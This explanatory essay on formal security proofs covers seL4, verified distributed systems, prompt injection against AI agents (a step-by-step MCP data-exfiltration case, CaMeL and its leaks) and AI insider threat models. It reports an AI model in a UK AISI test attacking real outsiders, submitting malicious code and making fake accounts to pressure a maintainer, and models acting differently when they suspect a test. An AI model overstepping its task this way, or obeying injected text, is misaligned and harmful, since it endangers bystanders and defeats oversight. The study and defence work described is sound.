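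The x86 and ARM processors that Ge tested had no instruction for flushing many of these components. Some components could not be switched off either, so some leaks were impossible to close. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since worked on a RISC-V design with the missing features. One instruction flushes all the state inside the core and then waits until a set time. The design also has a large cache that the kernel can divide flexibly and flush one part at a time.

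The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. One difficulty is that functional correctness concerns a program's results, while cache leaks depend on which addresses the program touches while computing them. seL4's existing correctness proof goes through an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) asks how to prove that the C program touches only addresses within a given region of memory, given that the Haskell program does and that the C program behaves like it. The existing proof does not settle this, since two programs can compute the same result while touching different addresses.

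In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with time protection* (Sison, 2026), Sison reported that a new approach to one key part had removed the main reason the work kept breaking seL4's older proofs. Even when finished, the theorem will apply only to processors that meet the new hardware requirements. Dedicated instructions also make the proof easier. If a processor has no flush instruction, a kernel can try to push out old cache contents by loading other data, but Sison's group found that they could not verify this without an exact model of how the cache chooses what to replace. Manufacturers would probably be even less willing to publish those details than to add an instruction.

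### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several servers, which must keep their data consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. Its protocols are hard to get right, which makes them good candidates for proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were meant to give.

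The bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code, in the specifications, the supporting tools, and the "shim layer". The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to operating system services such as the network and disk. For example, if this layer reported data as saved before the disk had stored it, a correct protocol could lose the data in a crash.

A specification can also be too weak. Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention the question of whether a server must carry out each request at most once. A client that gets no reply may send its request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated requests, a server can satisfy it and still make the same payment twice, an example of the *wrong goal*.

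The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. Faria (2017) quoted this result in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, because he thought the abstract alone could mislead. He was right to add it, because a reader who saw only the count of 16 bugs could conclude that verification had failed. The bugs were all outside the verified protocols, which shows that verification had worked for the part it covered.

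One response is to check automatically that the unverified code cannot invalidate the proof about the rest. Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, did this for an Amazon Web Services program of more than 100,000 lines that includes a key-exchange protocol. They verified about 1 percent of the code in detail in less than three person-months. They then used automatic analyses to check that the remaining code neither sends out the protocol's secrets nor violates the conditions that the detailed proof depends on. The combined result still assumes, among other things, that parallel parts of the program do not interfere by accessing the same data at the same time.

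### Using a published list of assumptions

With seL4's list of assumptions, a defender can skip most of the kernel and concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly, the start-up code and the drivers of devices with direct memory access. The seL4 developers have taken this approach themselves, devoting much of the July 2026 release to validating assumptions and auditing unverified code in verified configurations for the next major release. Both releases fixed security problems, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of those fixed in the second.

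Such lists of assumptions will matter for more software as proofs become easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Verification on that scale used to be impractical because it took experts years. Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler, but they still depend on a correct specification and a model of the processor.

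Listing a proof's assumptions does not establish that they hold on a particular machine, and the list may be incomplete. For example, the seL4 kernel accesses memory through translation tables that it can change. Its developers proved a set of conditions under which this causes no trouble, but they acknowledge that their proof checker does not ensure that this set is complete, so readers have to trust that nothing is missing.

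The list also doesn't show whether the theorem covers what a programmer expects. The seL4 manual describes in English what each request to the kernel does. Researchers who verified a library for seL4 programs assumed that the kernel behaves as described, but nobody had proved that its formal specification satisfies those descriptions. This is hardest to prove for requests that wait for another process, because any number of unrelated events can occur before the kernel answers. Sison reported in 2026 that proofs for a few of these requests were almost complete.

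## AI agents steered by the text they read

seL4 can stop a program from exceeding its permissions, but not from misusing the ones it has. This matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides what to do with tools such as an email account or a web browser. Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running on the verified kernel and facing AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. With every function available to the agent, 48 percent of the attacks succeeded, against 52 percent without seL4. The kernel enforced its rules, but the rules allowed everything the attacks needed.

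Protocol proofs have a similar problem, because they usually assume that honest parties run a fixed program. In Needham–Schroeder, for example, *B* has a fixed response to each valid message and ignores everything else, so a proof can cover every step *B* might take. An AI agent's next step depends on what its model has read, some of which an attacker may have written. The assumption is then false, even though nobody has stolen a key or replaced any software. The attacker here is the person who wrote the text, not a model acting on its own.

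### A leak in which every message is valid

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case reported by the security company Snyk. An agent can use two tool servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to text. Both follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines how agents find and call tools. The user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction.

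| Step | Message | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the page | The user's request |
| 2 | The web server returns the text | The attacker, who wrote the page |
| 3 | The agent requests a local file | The attacker's text |
| 4 | The file server returns the contents | The user's private data |
| 5 | The agent sends a web request containing those contents | The attacker's text and the private data |

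Each message has the right format and comes from an authorised sender. Encrypting the connections would not help, because the attacker never touches them and only publishes a page.

As with noninterference, comparing runs reveals the leak. If two runs differ only in the file's contents, the attacker receives different requests in step 5. The agent's behavior also depends on the page, since it opens the file when the hidden text is present and doesn't when only that text is removed. Untrusted text therefore controls the agent's actions, and one of those actions sends private data to the attacker. Blocking either flow would prevent the leak, but neither server has access to the whole path, and nothing in the protocol links the later tool calls to the summary the user asked for.

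### Three additions to the Dolev–Yao attacker

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper from the same project, keep the attacker's control of the network and add three powers:

| Power | What the attacker can do | Requirement that should stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Put instructions into a tool's output that the model then follows | Outside text must not change the agent's instructions |
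| Capability inflation | Forge or exaggerate the description in which a tool or agent declares what it can do | Each description must carry cryptographic proof of its origin |
| Delegation amplification | Pass on more authority than the user or another agent granted | An agent may delegate only permissions that it holds |

The later paper extends the first power to web pages and messages from other agents. The original deduction rules describe what the attacker can work out from messages, but prompt injection changes what an honest participant does.

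The delegation requirement is easy to state precisely. If *P*(*A*) is the set of permissions that *A* originally received and *D*(*A*, *B*) is the set that *A* passes to *B*, then

*D*(*A*, *B*) ⊆ *P*(*A*)

must hold for every pair of agents. Suppose *B* may only read a calendar but gives *C* permission to read and change it. *D*(*B*, *C*) then contains a permission that is missing from *P*(*B*), so the condition fails.

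The models separate the attacker's actions from the protocol's and from harmless events such as an expiring password, so a failed check also shows whether the failure requires an attacker. One failure in MCP does not require an attacker, since a session can open and close normally while the credential it used stays valid.

### AgentThread's results for five protocols

AgentThread, a system by Zheng and colleagues, extracts each requirement from the text of a protocol's specification and records its source and strength ("must", "should" or "may"). After human review and automatic checks, a compiler turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps. The model checker TLC then searches for a sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden state. Where possible, AgentThread replays that sequence on the protocol's actual software.

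The five protocols cover tool use, delegation between agents, identity, coding agents in text editors and the management of agents. Of the 55 cases (eleven checks on each protocol), 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or were not checked. All five fell short on keeping complete records of what agents did and on managing credentials.

Only some of these 35 findings are violations of a specification. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, but its standard software violated this requirement by passing five test injections through unchanged. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) places no limit on what agents may delegate, so when it failed the delegation check, it failed a requirement that Zheng and colleagues had added. That requirement is sensible, but the total depends partly on which checks they chose.

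They also ran 80 implementation tests. Some reproduced a failure on running software, while others showed that the code had no function that could enforce the requirement. According to the summary, tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, but the detailed results list more, including several for the text-editor protocol that are classed in the summary as flaws in the specification only.

Another 30 failures appeared only when protocols were combined. Zheng and colleagues modelled eight pairings, including some of a protocol with itself, and checked 43 requirements. When MCP is paired with A2A, injected text in a tool's output reaches the software that connects the two protocols. That software then gives another agent more authority than that agent should have, and neither protocol's records cover the step. Only two of the eight pairings had any implementation tests, so most of these failures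 have appeared only in the models so far.

None of the protocols assigns responsibility for the connecting software, so nobody is clearly responsible for fixing problems in it. Of the security-relevant controls that Zheng and colleagues traced, only identity verification in the Agent Network Protocol was both assigned by a specification and enforced by the software.

### What follows if the model may do anything

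AgentThread does not represent how a language model works internally. Once injected text has reached the agent, TLC tries every action on the list, such as reading a file or sending a request. The two possible outcomes, finding a violation or finding none, therefore differ greatly in strength as evidence.

If TLC finds no violation, no choice among the listed actions can cause one, however the language model was trained and however badly it behaves. But this result covers only runs of up to 12 operations with a few agents and tools. Anything the real agent can do that is not on the list, such as running commands on the computer, is a *missing behaviour*.

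If TLC finds a violation, the protocol fails to prevent it, but a given language model might take those steps often, rarely or never. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 949 injected tasks each. With no added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. A protocol model that lets the agent do anything does not capture this difference. The measured rates may also understate the risk, because defences tested against fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt.

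The unrestricted model also makes failures very common. In the earlier AgentRFC study, 20 of the 21 requirements for combined protocols failed. This count shows that the protocols rely on the language model for safety, but it is a poor way to rank them by risk. Zheng and Zhang label a violation "Model-Fail" when it results from an unsupported assumption in the formal model. An agent obeying hidden text does not belong in that category, because real agents do this.

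Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the same freedom to prove that some defences work. In his attacker model, the attacker decides which texts the language model reads as instructions and when it follows them. This rules out spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the language model will not follow it, because the attacker can choose a language model that follows marked text anyway. Spotlighting may still help in practice, but any proof that it works has to assume that the language model does not follow marked text.

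Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. A calendar assistant that sends the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting reveals private data on purpose. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same task and the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, some input would also let him tell them apart using the reference agent. An injection that extracts the calendar passes this test because a genuine meeting request would have revealed it too, but one that extracts a password reset code fails. The definition comes from work on Spectre, which compares a processor that speculates with one that does not.

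His main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its task, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. In the web-page example, the agent would lose its file and network tools on receiving the page. It could still write the summary but could not email it to a colleague. This limitation does not violate relative security, because the reference agent loses the same tools. A monitor that refuses every request is also relatively secure.

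Even this attacker can trigger only one call per injection, and the language model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model whose compliance depends on a secret it has read. It also doesn't cover leaks through the number or timing of messages, or tools such as search engines, whose replies depend on the query.

### A security game that nobody can score

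Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) adapt the security games of cryptography in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They call a chatbot, classifier or agent an AIOracle, which first learns from data and then answers prompts. A condition φ determines whether a result is acceptable, meaning both helpful and harmless, given the prompt and its context, which includes emails and tool outputs, for example.

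The completeness game has no attacker. A system is *p*-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p*. The security game gives the attacker some combination of four powers: seeing the trained model, altering its training data, supplying context and querying the model. He also chooses the final prompt, and he wins if the result violates φ. A separate rule excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants fly and then asking whether they do. His advantage is

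Adv = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − *p*)

If an agent that summarises email produces an unacceptable result 2 percent of the time without an attacker, and an attacker can raise this to 30 percent, the attacker's advantage is 0.28. Subtracting the ordinary error rate keeps the agent's own mistakes from counting as attacks.

In the signature game, the challenger can run a program to check a forgery. Villa and colleagues say that no program can compute φ, so the challenger in the agent game cannot determine who won. The agent game can still define a secure agent, but measuring or proving anything about a particular agent requires a narrower condition, such as "the agent sends no money to a new recipient".

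Their main theorem splits φ into two conditions, φ₁ and φ₂. A "creative" AIOracle produces results that satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects them according to φ₁. If each oracle is complete and secure for its own condition, the combination is complete and secure for φ. Permission systems for agents have a similar structure, because they check each proposed action before it happens. In one such system, Progent, a language model can update the rules during a task. A malicious tool result might lead that model to loosen the rules, so Villa and colleagues recommend a separate filter for the updates.

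The theorem resembles a reduction, but it relies on two more AI systems that somebody has to show are secure, rather than on a problem that people have tried for decades to solve. Villa and colleagues accept that the filter may need to be about as complex as the system it checks. When the filter rejects an answer, the combination returns an empty one, so its helpfulness depends on how often the filter rejects answers and on how φ treats empty ones.

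### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't need to judge whether a text is malicious. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, one language model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. This model writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a summary, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

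For the web-page request, the program would fetch the page, pass it to the quarantined model and show the user the summary. The program has no step that reads a file, so the hidden text cannot cause a file to be read, even if the quarantined model follows every instruction in it. The text can still make the summary false. If the program branches, the text can also influence which branch the agent takes. The policies are meant to stop harmful values from reaching permitted calls, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to someone who is not allowed to see it.

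A program can also leak data through its choice of which permitted value to send. Suppose it asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an email and the user's private notes, then replies to the email with a 1 or a 0. Both numbers are public, so a check on the data being sent allows either. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the notes, and the sender then learns something about them. Dongol proves that this leak occurs in his model of CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tracks the conditions behind each value and is meant to prevent the leak.

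*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, goes further with a small programming language for agents and a machine-checked noninterference theorem. One version of the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted input. It allows for the randomness of language models by comparing the probabilities of what an observer sees, but ignores information leaked by whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a value would have changed on a path the program did not take. CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on the interpreter's code as well as the design.

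Agents complete fewer tasks when they run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment in which one agent directs four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent had seen any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent cannot add a step when it finds something unexpected, because it can only follow paths already in its program. The tests used no data policies, which might have blocked further tasks.

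In return, the average success rate of attacks on a second benchmark fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining successes all exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants that contained an injected instruction, and a directing agent put a summary of the data into its request to a third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system departed from the user's request even though each agent followed its own program.

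Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. It lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Their argument for the repaired system covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from only one other. It does not yet cover agents that share memory or send messages freely.

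## An AI system as the attacker

In prompt injection, a person writes the text and the AI model follows it. An AI system can also be the attacker, either because a criminal directs it or because it does something nobody asked for. Existing proofs already cover such an attacker, however clever it is, because they cover every strategy within the attacker model's limits. The Dolev–Yao attacker may take any sequence of steps that the rules allow, and the computational adversary may be any algorithm that runs within the time limit.

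A security theorem also applies to an attacker that runs many copies of an AI system. Suppose a theorem shows that any attacker with a certain running time has at most a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance of success. If about a million (2²⁰) copies each work separately for that long, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁹⁶ = 2⁻⁷⁶. If the copies exchange results, they count as one attacker with a million times the running time, and the designer has to apply the theorem with that longer running time.

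AI can, however, change how quickly people find modelling gaps, how much an attack costs and how much confidence a hardness assumption deserves. The lattice results of November 2026 are an example of lost confidence. Cost matters most in theorems about rational attackers. In the two-bank example, an outsider who expected to gain £900 had no reason to pay a £1,000 bribe. If an AI agent could get the same access for £100, the attack would be profitable and the protocol would no longer be secure in that model.

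### Faster and cheaper attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software written for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. But agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. For now, they are also easy to detect, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

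The NCSC's examples of such weaknesses are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface. These might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody was likely to look, but an agent can find them in minutes. A forgotten key makes the assumption that the key is secret false, though it does not refute any theorem about the protocol.

In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that AI was also helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The chief executive said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that major technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update. At that time, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Linux has no security proof, so the flaws in its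 kernel were not modelling gaps.

The NCSC's finding that the weaknesses were not new applies to attacks by people using widely available tools, and more capable models may do more. The NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, this was a response to two AI models solving the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a way in that its designers had not prepared. This resembles finding a modelling gap more than searching for forgotten keys does. There is little published evidence of AI finding gaps in proved systems, but the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exposed a bug in a proof checker.

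### Protocol models written by AI

AI can also help defenders with the expert work of building formal models. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a prose description of a protocol into a Tamarin model without human help. The system divides the work among three AI agents. The Architect writes the protocol's rules and runs Tamarin after adding each one, to check that an honest run can still finish. The Auditor writes the security goals as formulas. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's results and decides which agent should work next and what it should fix, but writes no part of the model itself.

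The test set consisted of ten protocols with existing Tamarin models, 101 variants with harmless changes and 38 variants with a planted flaw. Xiao and colleagues compared MASTA with three general coding agents, giving each system an hour per protocol. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| System and language model | Message steps match the expert's | Security goals match | Tamarin's verdicts match | Harmless changes captured | Planted flaws detected |
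|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA, Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 0.745 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.866 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.758 | 0.753 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.961 |

MASTA and OpenCode use the same language model, so the difference between them comes from how MASTA organises the work. On average, MASTA needed 21 minutes and between ten and eleven runs of Tamarin per task.

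The perfect score for planted flaws is less impressive than it looks. A flaw counts as detected if Tamarin refutes at least one of the goals that the flaw should break. If a generated model has its own mistakes, it could fail the same goal because of them, and the flaw would still count as detected.

For someone who wants a proof, the relevant measure is the verdict score, which is only 0.567 for MASTA. Part of the shortfall arises because the scoring deducts points when a proof is shorter than the expert's, so a 40-step proof scores 0.4 if the expert's has 100 steps. The deduction is needed because if the protocol in a model can never run, no secret ever leaks and Tamarin proves secrecy at once. Even so, "proved" is not yet a reliable verdict when an AI system has written the model. On one of the ten protocols, all four systems scored below 0.1.

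The benchmark is also easier than much real work. It includes only protocols that Tamarin can analyse automatically within ten minutes. This would have excluded the WPA2 analysis, which took two hours of computation and needed human guidance. Some of the expert models are public, so the language models may have seen them in training. On the other hand, newer language models might score higher.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, keep a person involved because a generated model can pass verification and still describe the wrong protocol. Their language model first fills in a structured summary, which records for example who creates each value, which checks come before which events and which keys the attacker may steal. A person corrects the summary, and only then does the system generate the formal model. To direct the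 reviewer's attention, the system gives each entry *f* a priority:

priority(*f*) = max(1 − evidence(*f*), 1 − consistency(*f*)) × impact(*f*)

Evidence measures how directly the source text supports the entry, consistency measures how well the entry fits the others, and impact measures how much a mistake would matter. For example, an entry about key theft with evidence 0.4, consistency 0.9 and impact 0.9 would have a priority of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A description with evidence 0.2 and impact 0.1 would have a priority of at most 0.1.

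Assumptions about the attacker deserve this attention because the system also repairs models that fail, and it could do so by weakening the attacker. Murray and van Oorschot describe the same moral hazard for human authors. Li and colleagues therefore design the repair step to preserve the attacker powers that the reviewer has approved.

A protocol written in the language that Wilson and colleagues designed doesn't have to be translated from prose, but somebody still has to write it and choose the right security goals.

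### What a model of an AI insider must specify

A company that gives an AI agent accounts, files and tools puts it inside the defences. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) lists security assumptions that such agents are likely to break, including that a person makes the critical decisions, that users behave predictably and that logs reliably record what happened. The report also notes that it is hard to say where an agent ends and its environment begins. This is a problem for the notation *M* ∥ *A*, because the agent belongs to the system *M* while it does its job and to the attacker *A* when it misuses its access.

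A model of an AI insider has to answer at least five questions:

| Part of the model | Question | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which files, tools and accounts can the agent use? | It may use them in any order and combination |
| Knowledge of the defences | Does it know how they work? | It knows the design but not the secret keys |
| Copies | Can several copies act together? | One adversary controls them all |
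| Goals | What is it trying to achieve? | Any outcome that the owner wants to prevent |
| Conduct under test | Does it behave in tests as it does in use? | Good conduct in tests guarantees nothing about use |

Cryptographers already make most of these assumptions. Their adversary knows the protocol and controls all corrupted participants at once. A designer also should not rely on outsiders to notice coordination between copies, or on filters to catch every harmful message.

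Access is harder to handle. If an agent's job is to change a company's software, no access rule can stop it from making harmful changes without also stopping useful ones. Key-exchange models use a freshness rule to exclude trivial wins, but an equivalent rule for the agent would have to separate harmful changes from useful ones, and nobody can define that difference in general.

Copies of an AI system with different tasks may also have different goals. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion between people who attack machine-learning models. It describes each attacker by objectives, knowledge and capabilities, which one can write as a triple (*O*, *K*, *C*). Suppose attacker 1 wants an input that a model misclassifies, and attacker 2 wants to replicate that model. Attacker 1 sends many queries and normally discards all the answers except the successful one. If he sells the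 rest to attacker 2, they add to attacker 2's knowledge, *K*₂, and make the model easier to replicate.

One attack can also hinder another. Duddu and colleagues predicted that planting bad examples in a model's training data makes the model harder to copy, so an attacker who plants them and one who wants to copy the model would have no reason to collude. The framework helps analysts guess which combinations to test, but a worst-case proof does not need it, because the proof can assume a single attacker with the knowledge *K*₁ ∪ *K*₂ and the capabilities *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, who wins by achieving either objective.

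### RAND's attacker levels

When no proof is available, defenders often grade attackers by their resources instead. RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which concerns the theft of trained models:

| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate effort for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
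| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels are useful for deciding how much to spend on defence. They are not attacker models in the mathematical sense, because a budget does not determine which actions an attacker can take. The levels also depend on the price of skilled work. If agents do in hours what used to take a specialist weeks, a level 2 attacker can attempt operations that used to require level 3. An AI insider fits the scale badly because it has an employee's access, works at machine speed, and the victim pays its running costs.

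### Goals and conduct under test

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside its assigned target during a test by UK AISI. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

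Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They resumed it from the summary that Mythos 5 used in place of its full history, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

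After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A mistaken belief therefore does not fully explain its behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They could not confirm this explanation because they lacked details of the model's training. For an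 attacker model, the incident suggests that an insider can attack just to finish an ordinary assigned task, without wanting to harm anyone.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
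| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The identical scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, but it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

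These rates may not match real use, because a model may attack more readily if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and less readily if it suspects a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

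Like noninterference, behaving the same in tests and in real use is a property defined by comparing runs. To check it directly, researchers would need a test and a real situation that are identical except that one is a test. They cannot ethically create the real situation when the behavior being studied is an attack on a stranger, so they have to make simulations more convincing and remain uncertain whether the model would act differently in real use.

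### Whether deterrence works

The covert model and the rational model help a designer only if the designer knows what the attacker stands to gain and lose. In the AISI study, the AI models' stated reasons for holding back fell into two groups, practical obstacles and concerns about scope or harm. Fear of punishment was not a separate category. This is weak evidence, because an AI model's written reasoning may leave out what influences it.

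The effect of suspected testing looks more like deterrence. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, models that suspect their conduct is being tested generally don't attack, just as a covert attacker doesn't when he expects detection. But training may have taught the models to behave well in situations that resemble tests. A larger penalty could distinguish between the two explanations, since only an attacker who cares about the consequences would respond to it.

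The size of the penalty *L* is also unclear. The operator can shut a model down, retrain it or withdraw its access. A model that is only trying to finish a task would lose at most the chance to finish it if shut down, and another copy might finish it anyway. A model with longer-term goals could lose much more. Designers don't know which case they face, so they should not base a security claim on a value of *L*.

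The detection rate ε is still useful even if an agent does not fear punishment, because detection lets the operator stop the agent and repair the damage. Penalties can also influence the people and companies who run agents, if someone can identify and prosecute them. Practical obstacles, rather than fear, stopped some attacks in the AISI scenarios. In one, Mythos 5 failed to get an email account or pass the check that blocks automated sign-ups. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that more capable models may overcome such obstacles, which might partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

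### Containing AI by proof

Some researchers want to use proofs to protect people from AI systems far more capable than today's. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro note that a simple program can check a proof that took great intelligence to find. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and run the program only if the proof passes the check. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that refuses to run code without such a proof.

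*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the notation *M* ∥ *A* ⊨ *P*, *M* is now a model of the relevant part of the world, *A* is the AI system and *P* is the safety specification.

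Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI would occur in the physical and human world. Nobody can model a human body or a society in enough detail, or measure its current state precisely enough, to prove what effects an action will have. For example, one might prove that a laboratory machine's control software accepts only orders for molecules on an approved list, but proving that none of those molecules will ever harm anyone would require a model of every person who might be exposed to them.

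One reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues build into their framework, is that the world model need not be exact. It can allow for many possibilities and give an upper limit on the probability of harm, much as an engineer designs a bridge for more weight than it should ever carry. ProVerif's simplifications are safe for a similar reason, because they only help the attacker. Allowing for many possibilities covers uncertainty that the modellers know about, but not a *missing behaviour*. Processor designers did not foresee Spectre even though they had complete plans of their chips, and modellers have no such plans for a society.

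Another reply is that AI systems could reduce the effort by helping to write the models and proofs. But in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the system that writes the proof may be the attacker. The proof checker then has to withstand deliberate attempts to get a false proof accepted, which makes bugs like the one in Lean more serious than they are for honest mathematicians. A person still has to decide whether the specification matches what people want.

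Dickson's objection is strongest against broad claims such as "this system will never harm anyone". Narrower claims are more promising. In the AISI incident, a test network with no internet connection would have protected the maintainer. A proof that the network's software passes no messages to the outside would not need a theory of human behaviour or of Mythos 5's goals, and it would cover every model AISI might test. UK AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which is the same requirement as "for every attacker" in a security theorem.

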